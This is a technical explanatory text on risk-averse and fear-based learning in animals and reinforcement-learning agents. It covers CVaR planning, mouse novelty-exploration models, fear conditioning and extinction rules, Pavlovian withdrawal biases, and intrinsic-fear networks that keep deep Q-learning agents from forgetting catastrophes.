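Z is the total reward, and q(u) is the level that Z is at or below with probability u. The α here is not the learning rate. When α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and smaller values of α make the agent more cautious.

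Take a visit that brings +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. On average it is worth +0.49. The worst 5% of cases are made up of the 1% that cost 50 and another 4% that bring 1, so

CVaR₀.₀₅ = (0.01 × −50 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −9.2

An agent that maximises the average outcome makes the visit, while one with α = 0.05 stays at home, where it gets 0. The decision switches at α = 0.51, so even an agent that considers only the worse half of its possible outcomes (α = 0.5) would stay at home.

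We can also get −9.2 by making the bad outcome more likely and taking the ordinary average. Multiplying its probability by 1/α = 20 raises it from 1% to 20% and leaves 80% for the good outcome, so the average is 0.2 × −50 + 0.8 × 1 = −9.2. In general, CVaR is the average an agent would get if an adversary made bad outcomes as likely as possible without multiplying any probability by more than 1/α. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) proves a version of this for Bayes-adaptive planning, where the adversary can make dangerous worlds more likely, bad luck within each world more likely, or both, within the same overall limit. A risk-averse planner therefore behaves partly like one with a more pessimistic prior.

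In a plan with several steps, the agent can apply α once to the total (precommitted CVaR) or afresh at every step (nested CVaR). *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes both versions. Shen and colleagues use nested CVaR because it takes less computation. Suppose each of three turns carries a 1% chance of death and α is 0.05. Nested CVaR treats each turn as a 20% risk, which gives a 49% chance of dying over the visit. Precommitted CVaR is more cautious, because it multiplies the total risk of just under 3% by 20, which gives 59%. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) also found precommitted CVaR more cautious within single trials of the balloon task, a standard test in which people earn more the further they pump up a balloon, until it bursts.

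When the agent can survive its losses, the order can reverse, making nested CVaR the more pessimistic measure. Suppose each of two steps has an independent 5% chance of costing 10. Nested CVaR treats both losses as certain and gives −20, although both occur only once in 400 times. Precommitted CVaR gives −10.5.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and colleagues sorted the 26 mice into three groups by their behaviour. The twelve brave mice went from cautious to confident visits, came often for a while and then came less often. The five intermediate mice also became confident, but their visits didn't become less frequent afterwards. The nine timid mice never made a confident visit.

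In the fitted model, the groups start with similar estimates of the danger on turn two, averaging 0.22 for brave mice, 0.26 for intermediate and 0.28 for timid. They differ more in how firmly they hold those estimates and in how dangerous they think a longer stay is. Brave mice hold their estimates loosely and see little extra danger in staying. A few safe visits change their minds while the pool is still fairly full, so they stay longer and approach confidently.

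Timid mice are more like the mouse in the table with the firm belief, which would need 100 safe visits to lower its estimate to 0.07. The other mouse gets there in ten. The bonus pool runs low long before the hundredth visit, and what remains seldom outweighs the danger. The timid mouse therefore visits rarely and briefly, so it gathers evidence of safety even more slowly. Shen and colleagues call this self-censoring.

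It resembles the avoidance trap, but the pool keeps refilling, so the mouse keeps coming back. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, though this might take a very long time. The learned-threat model predicts instead that some mice will avoid the object permanently. The experiment was too short to show which prediction is right, but a longer one might settle the question.

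Shen and colleagues also fitted the model to the nine mice that already knew the object from their home cages. Eight behaved like the bravest mice in the main group, and the ninth was intermediate. Compared with 11 brave mice from the main group, the nine had lower, more certain estimates of danger and a smaller pool, so familiarity seems to have reduced both their fear and their curiosity. Three started out almost certain the object was safe. The other six were briefly cautious, either because the new place made them doubt the object or because they had forgotten some of what they knew.

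These fits are weak evidence that mice plan like this. Shen and colleagues fitted nine adjustable numbers per mouse (six for the hazard beliefs, plus α, G₀ and f) to only four or five summary statistics, so the fits show only that a planner of this kind can produce the behaviour. The model treats time inconsistently. One turn stands for 30 seconds when the model times a change of phase, but an extra turn at the object adds only 1.5 seconds to a visit. The model also cannot reproduce the shorter visits that a few real mice made later on, because its visits can only get longer and less frequent.

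### Risk aversion or a pessimistic prior

In the model, either a low α or a high prior estimate of danger can make a mouse timid, and Shen and colleagues couldn't tell from the data which was responsible. For each mouse, they found a range of good fits, in which a more risk-averse mouse with a more optimistic prior behaved much like a less risk-averse mouse with a more pessimistic one. When they simulated mice with known settings and tried to recover those settings from the behaviour, they recovered the size of the pool and its refill rate well, but not α or most of the hazard settings.

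This is unsurprising given how CVaR is calculated. A mouse that puts the danger at 1% and has an α of 0.05 values the visit above at −9.2, the same value as a mouse that puts the danger at 20% and averages over all outcomes.

The prior is more useful than α for explaining how the mice differed. Varying only the prior, with α fixed at 1 so that no mouse was risk-averse, fitted the whole range of behaviour just as well, whereas varying only α with one shared prior did not. For instance, some mice settled on visits of three turns and never stayed for four. A prior can make the fourth turn look especially dangerous, but lowering α makes the mouse more cautious about everything. The simplest reading is that the mice differed in what they expected, and that the experiment gives no good reason to assume they also differed in risk aversion.

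To tell pessimism from risk aversion, researchers would need a danger that is real, small and well learned. The object in the actual experiment posed no danger, so with enough visits either kind of mouse would conclude that it was harmless. Giving a danger 20 times the weight makes no difference when the danger is zero. Suppose instead that an object gives water on 99 visits in 100 and an unpleasant but harmless puff of air on the other one, and that a mouse values these at +1 and −50. After enough contact to learn the true rate, a mouse that was only pessimistic would value a visit at +0.49 and keep going. A risk-averse mouse would know the same rate and still stay away. The researchers would have to force the contact at first, because otherwise both mice might visit too rarely to learn the rate.

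Testing the same mouse in several environments should also help, because α should stay the same if it is a lasting trait, while the prior changes from place to place. The fitted α was higher for the familiar-object mice than for the brave mice, which is strange if α is a trait, but this result may really reflect a difference in their priors.

### CVaR in artificial agents

An engineer can set the prior and α separately, so doesn't have to tell them apart. The choice between them still matters, because caution about chance remains after experience has reduced the caution that comes from a prior. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR only to the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The agent's value estimates tend to be too low at first and approach the true values as it collects data. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total reward, so their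 agent stays cautious about bad luck even in a world it knows well. Applying CVaR to the total reward seems better for an agent with one life wherever some of the danger is random.

CVaR can't replace a prior, however. If an agent assigns a danger zero probability, multiplying by 20 still gives zero. A very small α can also hide differences in risk. At α = 0.05, a visit with a 6% chance of death looks as bad as one with a 60% chance, because death fills the worst 5% of cases in both.

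Caution can also lower the average result. Rigter and colleagues tested their agent in a betting game with six rounds and a starting stake of 10. The chance of winning a round was unknown but fixed for the whole game, and averaged 10 in 11 across games. In about one game in 14, the odds were worse than even. A planner that maximised its average result finished with about 59, but lost everything in its worst 3% of games. The agent that planned for its worst 3% of games hardly bet at all, somewhat like a timid mouse, and finished with 10. When it planned for its worst fifth (α = 0.2), it averaged 47 overall and 20 in that worst fifth. In this game, a moderate α gave a little protection and moderately lowered the average.

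CVaR is also awkward to learn because the best action depends on how much the agent has gained or lost so far. An agent that has already lost a lot may be in its worst 5% of cases, while a luckier one in the same place is not. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding a running total to the state and rewarding each step for how it changes the shortfall from a target. In a test, a simulated robot lost 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. With a lower α, it took a longer route and entered fewer craters. But the method has so far worked only with tables of states, in a small grid.

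Muni and colleagues also cite recent proofs that a popular older way of breaking CVaR into steps doesn't find the best policy. Rigter and colleagues built their algorithm on this method, so their claim that it finds the optimum is in doubt, but the proofs don't cast doubt on the scores the algorithm achieved.

Methods that adjust a policy directly have a different weakness. With α = 0.05, only the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes affect the policy. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes how this slows learning, a problem known as blindness to success. These methods are particularly unsuited to real danger, because the agent learns mostly from disastrous episodes.

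CVaR can also be used to limit harm, as in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026). The policy that incurs a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred meets an average limit of 25. Its average cost over its worst 5% of episodes is 500, so a CVaR limit of 25 would rule it out.

### The cost of planning

Bayes-adaptive planning takes a great deal of computation because every possible sequence of events leads to a different belief. With two actions and two outcomes per step, a plan of five steps covers 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, and a plan of 20 steps covers about a trillion. Shen and colleagues limit plans to five steps, which is just enough for the longest visit and the trip home, so their simulated mouse hardly plans beyond its current visit.

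In the six-round betting game, a method that worked through the whole problem took 8,620 seconds. Rigter and colleagues' search, which samples promising sequences, did almost as well in about 18 seconds per game at its most cautious setting. It still ran 100,000 simulated games before its first bet and 25,000 before each later one. A larger driving task was too big to solve by working through the whole problem.

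A common shortcut is to plan as if the agent will learn nothing more. *EUBRL* (2025) describes the usual form, the mean MDP, in which the agent averages all the worlds it considers possible into one, plans in that one, and updates its belief only afterwards. This can make an agent too timid or too bold. It would never visit the possible feeder, because it plans with only the average of −0.4 per visit. It would also jump into the pit whose exit is either always open or always blocked. In the betting game, a CVaR planner that used the averaged world lost everything in its worst 3% of games, because that world gave a long run of losses almost no probability.

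Another option is to do most of the computing in advance. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, train a neural network on many sample tasks to turn a history of observations directly into an approximate belief, so later decisions take much less computing. They combine it with a short search before each action. More search clearly helped in a small grid world, but it made the agent slightly worse at finding the high point of an unknown function. The agent maximises average reward and has no special caution about danger. Training on the sample tasks is also safe only if mistakes there do no harm.

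Shen and colleagues suggest that animals may do something similar, with quick reactions that compress planning done earlier in life or over the course of evolution. If so, the learned-threat model and the planning model could both be right, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum might carry threat values that a planning system had helped to train. A mouse could then make short, cautious visits without planning five steps ahead each time.

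## Fear learning and its separate hold on choice

A default threat or a cautious plan can protect an animal before anything has hurt it. After an injury, it can also learn which cues came before the harm. Researchers study this with fear conditioning, in which they play a tone just before giving a rat a brief electric shock. After a few pairings, the rat freezes when it hears the tone. This is Pavlovian learning, in which a cue that predicts an outcome triggers a built-in response. Freezing doesn't stop the shock. An animal uses its instrumental system to learn which actions prevent harm, and the two systems can favour different actions.

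### Two rules for learning fear

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard rule in 1972. It moves the predicted threat V by a fixed fraction α of the prediction error:

V ← V + α(R − V)

R is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. This is the usual RL update without the value of the next state.

When several cues appear together, the rule adds up their predictions before calculating the error. Suppose a light already predicts the shock perfectly, and a researcher starts playing a tone with the light. The error is zero, so the rat learns nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, which psychologists call blocking, and *Novelty or Surprise?* quotes his suggestion that the shock no longer surprises the animal. Blocking could be dangerous, because if the light later fails to come on, the tone alone gives the rat no warning.

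In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals learn faster about a cue when its consequences have recently surprised them. Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning*, used a hybrid of the two rules:

V ← V + κa(R − V)

a ← η|R − V| + (1 − η)a

The associability, a, is a running average of recent surprise, and it acts as a learning rate that changes from trial to trial. κ scales it, and η sets how quickly it responds to new surprises. Both lines use the value of V from before the trial. The table covers eight trials in which a tone comes with a shock and three in which it doesn't. The fixed rule uses α = 0.3, and the hybrid uses κ = 1, η = 0.3 and a starting a of 0.3.

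| Trial | Shock | Fixed rule: V afterwards | Hybrid: learning rate used | Hybrid: V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | yes | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 3 | yes | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 8 | yes | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 9 | no | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 10 | no | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 11 | no | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The hybrid model learns faster at first because the early shocks are surprising. By the ninth trial its learning rate has fallen so far that the first missing shock barely changes its prediction, but the surprise raises the rate again. Yamamori and Robinson (2023) write in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* that such hybrids usually explain human fear learning better than models with a fixed learning rate.

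A changing rate has a drawback for a learner with one life. If the rat first hears ten harmless tones, the rate a falls to about 0.008. The first shock then raises V to only 0.008, and the second raises it to 0.31. Real animals also learn more slowly about a cue that previously had no consequence, an effect called latent inhibition. Slower learning makes sense when the past is a good guide, but it delays the response to a danger that has just appeared.

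Zhang and colleagues tested the hybrid on 15 people who saw coloured images before painful heat on the left or right arm. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, followed associability. Activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, also followed it. People sweated about equally whichever arm was in danger, but they tensed the muscles of the threatened arm more, and activity in the cerebellum followed the associability for that side. So even a simple fear response seems to combine a general alarm with separate learning about which part of the body to withdraw.

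It isn't settled whether the amygdala follows this rule. *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* found that amygdala activity fitted a model in which people work out when the cues have swapped meanings. The signal from that model was almost uncorrelated with Pearce-Hall associability.

### Learning from one shock

Fear learning can be very fast. *Induction- and conditioning-protocol dependent involvement of NR2B-containing NMDA receptors in synaptic potentiation* reports that rats froze about 11% of the time in a chamber before a single two-second shock, and 73% of the time when they returned 48 hours later. Other rats got five half-second shocks and later froze 90% of the time. If freezing is proportional to V, one shock raised V about four-fifths of the way to its level after five shocks, which implies an α of about 0.8. The estimate is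 rough because the shocks differed in length as well as number.

With α = 0.8, however, the Rescorla-Wagner rule also makes learned fear fade very fast. If a predator attacks at a water hole, V rises to 0.8, but a single safe visit lowers it to 0.16. A designer could avoid this by using separate learning rates for harm and safety. With 0.8 for harm and 0.05 for safety, V would still be 0.48 after ten safe visits. Yamamori and Robinson describe human studies that fit separate rates. In one, people prone to worry learned more from threat, and people with more physical symptoms of anxiety learned more from safety.

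### Generalisation to similar cues

An animal that has survived one snake needs to fear the next, even though it will not look exactly the same. In 2008, Shmuel Lissek and colleagues measured this generalisation in people, using rings of different sizes. Participants received shocks after seeing the ring at one end of the size range, but never after the ring at the other end. They startled most at the ring that predicted the shock, and less as the rings differed more from it.

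The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces a similar slope if a cue consists of several features that each carry part of the prediction. If fear of a snake is spread equally over ten features and a new animal shares six of them, the new animal initially evokes 60% of the fear. Like SafeOpt, this depends heavily on a good measure of similarity. If the measure is too broad, the learner also avoids harmless objects such as sticks, and if it is too narrow, the learner has to be bitten by each kind of snake to learn to fear it.

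### Extinction suppresses fear without erasing it

In extinction, a researcher repeats the tone without the shock until the animal stops freezing. The fear often comes back, although the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats extinction as unlearning, in which V returns to zero and none of the original fear is left. In 1979, Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported that rats that had lost their fear of a cue in one place feared it again when returned to the place where they had been shocked. Fear can also return simply because time has passed.

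The usual explanation is that the animal learns a second, competing memory that predicts safety. Science in the Classroom's *Learning to let go* places this memory in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. Lebron et al. (2004) damaged part of this region in rats. The rats lost their fear normally during extinction, but at the start of the next day's test they froze 81% of the time, compared with 48% for sham-operated rats that had also undergone extinction and 72% for sham-operated rats that had not. The damaged rats therefore behaved as though extinction had never happened, and even the sham-operated rats that had undergone it seem to have regained some fear overnight.

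A simple formula shows how two memories can produce this:

expressed fear = F − cS

F is the original fear, S is the safety memory, and c is how well the animal recalls it in its present situation. Suppose F is 0.9 and S is 0.8. Where the animal learned that the tone was safe, c is 1, so the fear it shows is only 0.9 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.1. If c drops to 0.25 in another place, the fear it shows rises to 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7.

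This bias makes sense for a learner with only one life, because missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm. It also lets the animal become cautious again without a second injury. But fear can also return where there is no longer any danger, which is a common problem in exposure therapy for anxiety.

The way the danger ends also affects extinction. Yamamori and Robinson describe a rodent study in which the danger faded gradually instead of stopping at once. The animals were more likely to change the original memory and less likely to show fear later. A sudden stop probably looks like a new situation, so the animal stores it separately from the original memory.

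Some experiments may have erased fear. Recalling a memory seems to make it changeable for a limited time. In *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace*, people who had extinction within this period showed no return of fear 18 months later, while those who had it outside the period showed fear again. Several other studies of people have found a similar effect, but others have not.

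### What is known of the circuits

The amygdala is essential for much of this learning. *The Fear Circuit Revisited* (Amano, Duvarci and colleagues, 2011) describes a route through it. Information about the cue enters the lateral nucleus, and most of the output to the brainstem areas that produce fear responses leaves from the central nucleus. The lateral and central nuclei have no direct connection, but the basomedial nucleus links them.

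The fear memory lasts a long time. *Amygdala's involvement in facilitating associative learning-induced plasticity* describes rats that froze less after amygdala damage, even when the damage came 16 months after conditioning, a large part of a rat's life. According to *Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala* (Sun, Gooch and Sah, 2020), there is strong evidence that changing connections in the amygdala support fear learning, but no known mechanism fully explains it.

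Freezing and avoidance also depend on partly different circuits. Manassero, Renna and colleagues (2018), in *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses*, damaged parts of the amygdala in rats four weeks after training. Rats with damage to the lateral or central nucleus no longer froze but still moved away from the threatening cue, while rats with damage to the basal nucleus froze but no longer avoided it. A researcher who measured only freezing would wrongly conclude that the first group had lost their fear.

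### Fear as a bias on choice

Pavlovian fear can change a choice even when the instrumental system has learned what to do. Yamamori and Robinson write this as an extra term in the value of an action:

score = Q(s, a) + πV(s)

Q(s, a) is the learned value of action a in state s, and π, here a number rather than a policy, is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. The bias applies only to certain actions. It tends to hold back movement when people expect a future punishment, but makes active escape more likely when the threat is already present. It therefore becomes a problem when someone has to act to prevent a future punishment.

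*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, by Mahajan and colleagues, asks whether such a bias could make exploration safer. Their agent learns ordinary action values from rewards and punishments together. It also keeps a separate estimate of punishment for each state, V_p, which it learns only from the negative part of the reward:

p = −min(R, 0)

The agent corrects this estimate with the usual prediction error, using p in place of the reward.

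When the agent chooses, it combines the two with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)Q + ωV_p

score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q

The agent then chooses at random, but is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. Suppose going forward has a Q of 0.5, withdrawing has a Q of 0.1, and V_p is 0.4.

| Fear weight ω | Score for going forward | Score for withdrawing |
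|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

With a weight of 0.9, the agent usually withdraws, although it has learned that going forward is much better.

The flexible version changes ω according to recent surprise, an idea taken from Pearce and Hall. With the settings for the main maze, the updates are

Ω ← 0.94Ω + 0.06|δ|

ω = min(6.5Ω, 1)

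δ is the instrumental system's prediction error, and Ω is the running average of its size. Fear has a strong influence while the agent's predictions are poor, and less as they improve.

### Fixed and flexible fear in a grid world

In the main simulation, an agent had to cross a maze of squares to reach a reward of 1. Painful squares gave −0.1, and some moves did not go as intended. Mahajan and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured safety by the total pain and efficiency by the total number of steps.

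Up to a weight of 0.5, more fear meant less pain but more steps. With a fixed weight of 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it kept withdrawing and had trouble finding the reward. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with a weight of 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because the stray moves kept leading to unexpected outcomes.

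Too much fixed fear can limit what an agent learns about a larger reward. Another maze had a reward of 0.1 on the left and one of 1 on the right, behind a painful patch that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without the fear system went to each side about equally often, because the longer walk made the larger reward only slightly better. As the fixed weight on fear rose, the agent learned less and less about the reward on the right, similar to the avoidance trap in the mouse model.

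When Mahajan and colleagues moved the reward halfway through training, the flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 was slow to change its behaviour. The researchers also found suitable flexible settings for several other mazes, including one with a moving predator that ended the episode on contact.

These results show that flexible fear can work, but they probably overstate how useful it would be in an unfamiliar place. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best settings in each maze, and they claim only that good settings exist. They also found that each maze had its own best fixed weight. In the main maze they compared the flexible agent with just three fixed weights, so a fixed weight near 0.42 might have done nearly as well.

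The agent's reflexes are a bigger problem. Mahajan and colleagues decided which actions counted as withdrawal by training the agent beforehand in the same maze, with the punishments but without the reward. They treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, but while evolution could plausibly give an animal an urge to back away from pain, it could not plausibly tell the animal which squares are painful in one particular maze.

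The agent also has no caution before its first surprise, because Ω and V_p both start at zero. Its first hit on a painful square raises ω only to about 0.04. Its first reward is a much bigger surprise, and a single error of that size would raise ω from zero to 0.39. The agent would therefore become more fearful after a pleasant surprise than after a painful one. Mahajan and colleagues say they had no principled way to choose the starting value of Ω. A default threat like the one in the mouse model could supply some early caution.

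They call the fear memory "un-erasable", but this is true only in that rewards can't cancel it. V_p still declines with safe experience, as the default threat does in the mouse model. The model therefore leaves out the second, safety memory that makes real fear so persistent.

### Touching jellyfish in virtual reality

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in people. In a virtual-reality game, 28 healthy volunteers met jellyfish of four colours over 240 trials, and had to either touch each one or pull their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. For one colour, touching avoided the shock 80% of the time, and for another, pulling back did. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the person did. After that, touching became safer for one and pulling back became safer for the other.

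If fear biases people towards withdrawal, they should sometimes pull back from a jellyfish they ought to touch. They should do this less in the second half, when the outcomes are more predictable. Participants learned the task, receiving about 89 shocks on average instead of the 120 expected by chance. But the direct measures of bias showed no significant effect. The test for a withdrawal bias in choices came close to significance (p = 0.0504), but there was no sign that this bias declined (p = 0.76). The corresponding tests on reaction times gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.15.

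The positive result comes from comparing four models of people's choices. Lower scores mean that a model is expected to predict new data better:

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Basic learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a constant preference for one action | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With fixed fear added | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With flexible fear instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

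The constant preference, which for most people was for touching, improved the scores most. Fixed fear hardly improved them, while flexible fear clearly did. This supports a bias that changes during the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about why the bias changes, because uncertainty only ever fell. Practice, tiredness or getting used to the shocks could also weaken a bias over 240 trials. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include cues that become less predictable.

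The game also offered no reward beyond avoiding shocks, so it could test whether fear affects people's choices, but not whether flexible fear helps them collect rewards safely.

### A separate memory or greater sensitivity to pain

A simpler agent could use one learning system and weight punishments more heavily, replacing each punishment p with λp. In the maze with two rewards, the painful route would be worth at most 1 − 0.5λ. The two sides were originally almost equal in value, so even a small increase in λ would send the agent to the safer reward. Mahajan and colleagues concede that a single system with greater punishment sensitivity might behave much like theirs, and they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

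The two explanations predict different behavior when a person has to approach something to stay safe. Greater sensitivity to shocks should make a person more likely to touch a jellyfish when touching prevents the shock, while a Pavlovian bias should make them less likely to touch it. The jellyfish game included this case, but its direct measures were inconclusive.

The model comparison gives somewhat better evidence for a separate bias. Shocks were the only outcome that mattered, so greater sensitivity to them would have made people's choices less random. All four models already adjusted randomness for each person, so a constant difference in punishment sensitivity can't explain why adding flexible fear improved the scores, although a sensitivity that changed over time might.

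Brain research also gives some support to the idea of a separate memory. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* found that activity in the striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex changed as soon as people received instructions about the threat. The amygdala's response followed their experience, with no sign that the instructions affected it. But the amygdala does more than store fear, and the review *The amygdala* describes neurons there that respond to rewards as well.

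For an engineer, the best argument for a separate memory may be that it preserves information. Suppose a feeding place offers food worth 0.5 and pain that subtracts 0.4. A single system stores only the total, 0.1, which it would also store for a safe place with very little food. If the animal has just eaten and food is worth half as much, the feeding place is worth 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. An agent with a separate record of pain can work this out immediately, while one that stored only the total would have to go back and get hurt to learn it.

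This argument supports storing harm separately, as constrained RL already does, but it doesn't require a reflex that overrides good decisions. Separate memory doesn't fully protect Mahajan and colleagues' agent, because the agent still adds fear and value together when it chooses. In the earlier example, if the Q for going forward rose from 0.5 to 2, an agent with a weight of 0.5 would favour going forward, however well it remembered the pain. Mahajan and colleagues also note that CVaR could produce similar caution without a Pavlovian system, though they doubt it would explain fear's effects on reaction times.

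Mahajan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), moves away from the simple bias. It treats the mistakes that Pavlovian responses cause as suboptimal and proposes a way for the dopamine system to combine several values optimally. That seems a better starting point for an artificial agent, which doesn't need to copy an animal's mistakes.

### Excessive avoidance as a model of anxiety

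A fixed fear weight that is too high produces behaviour similar to severe anxiety. The agent avoids places that might be painful, so it misses rewards and doesn't learn that it could reach them. Mahajan and colleagues also simulated chronic pain, using an agent that started in a painful place and could either stay still or move towards relief. The agent often stayed there when its fear weight was fixed, but learned to leave when the weight was flexible.

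They suggest that some anxious people may have trouble lowering their fear when a situation becomes predictable, rather than having too much fear all the time. If so, treatment should help them recognise which threats they can control, whereas reducing the fear itself would make more sense if their fear is always too high.

The evidence doesn't yet favour either explanation. Yamamori and Robinson report that Pavlovian bias is stronger in people with pathological anxiety, especially under threat of shock, which fits both. Studies of how quickly people adjust their learning rate (the η of the hybrid rule) also have mixed results. Combat veterans with worse post-traumatic symptoms adjusted it more in response to surprise, while people with greater social anxiety adjusted it less. A clearer test would be to follow anxious people as a threat becomes predictable and then unpredictable again, and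 measure whether their bias towards withdrawal changes with the threat's predictability.

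## Artificial agents with a learned fear signal

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* used a flexible fear weight mainly to model human behaviour, and its agents learned in small mazes. Engineers have also given fear signals to agents that run on deep neural networks. An extra problem is that these agents can forget which situations led to harm.

### Agents that forget catastrophes

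*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) describes this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the action values Q(s, a). A DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

Once an agent has learned to avoid a cliff, its recent experience contains no falls. If its replay buffer holds the last 10,000 steps, then after 10,000 safe steps the buffer has no examples of the danger. Keeping every experience helps only a little. With 100 falls among a million steps, a fall would turn up about once in every 300 batches of 32 samples. Meanwhile, updates for ordinary states also shift the network's estimates for the cliff edge, and eventually the agent walks off it again. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty leaves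 the buffer along with the fall. Storing a separate value for every state prevents this kind of forgetting, but is impractical when there are too many states to list.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player on a hill moves left or right by about 1% of the hill's width each turn. It earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. The DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it came to always move right and fell off the hill.

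Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, F(s), which predicts the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states just before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. F always trains on equal numbers from each, so dangerous states make up half of its lessons however rare they have become. The agent then subtracts the predicted danger from its learning target:

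y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and λ is the fear factor. If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a 10% predicted chance of falling subtracted 4 points from the target, more than the player could earn in four turns.

Unlike potential-based shaping, intrinsic fear doesn't give back its penalty when the agent leaves the feared place, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose as a result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The fear penalty would then lower that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The policy that is best under the penalty must do at least as well with the penalty included, so it gives up at most λε of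 the real reward per step.

With ε at 2% and λ at 0.5, the value used for Atari games, the loss is at most 0.01. With λ at 40, the bound rises to 0.8, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound also assumes an accurate fear network, though a second theorem shows that the loss from the network's errors shrinks as the network gets more data.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the result depended on the fear radius. A radius of 20 worked better than a radius of 5, with which some agents still failed often because the fear network signaled danger only when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. The mouse model has the same weakness when its default threat applies only at the object.

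The Atari results were mixed. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored, but the fearful agent learned to play. In Seaquest, a diving game, the fearful agent scored more but died about as often, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have traded lives for points. The agent could make that trade because its fear signal was a penalty rather than a limit on deaths.

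The paper counts catastrophes throughout training, so its comparison includes harm during learning. But the fear network can't recognise a danger until the agent has died from it several times, and the paper doesn't compare the method with constrained RL. Replaying catastrophes more often to the ordinary DQN didn't improve it, so the useful part is probably the separate record of the states that lead up to a catastrophe. The closest biological parallel is the durability of fear memory, since the agent's buffer never discards anything.

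### Mice and agents in the same arena

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with RL agents on the same task. Thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena about 2.75 m wide to reach water, and could hide behind obstacles on the way. A robot headed for any mouse it could see. If it got within 27.5 cm, the mouse was caught and received a blast of air.

The agents learned in a simulated copy of the arena, where they could see the robot only when it was in their line of sight. The main agent, TD-MPC2, learns a model of its surroundings and plans three steps ahead, each representing a quarter of a second. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being captured. Han and colleagues chose equal magnitudes because water and air blasts are both fairly mild.

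The standard agent succeeded almost as often as the mice but behaved very differently. The last column of the table describes a version modified to be more cautious.

| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% | not reported |
| Trips mainly along the walls | about 70% | 0% | fewer than mice |
| Trips that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
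| Average length of a trip, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The mice visited 77% of the arena, while the standard agent visited 21%. Mice often paused near the entrance or behind an obstacle when they couldn't see the robot, while the agent went straight for the goal. Mice began avoiding the robot after a single air blast, but the agents needed several. Agents trained with two other RL algorithms behaved just as recklessly.

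The agent's reward doesn't fully explain this. Its discount factor was 0.995, so seven extra steps would lower the value of an outcome by only about 3.4%. If every trip ends in a reward of +1 or −1, waiting that long would be worthwhile if it raised the success rate from 80% to 82%. Either waiting doesn't help in the simulator, or the agent never learned that it does, perhaps because it plans less than a second ahead.

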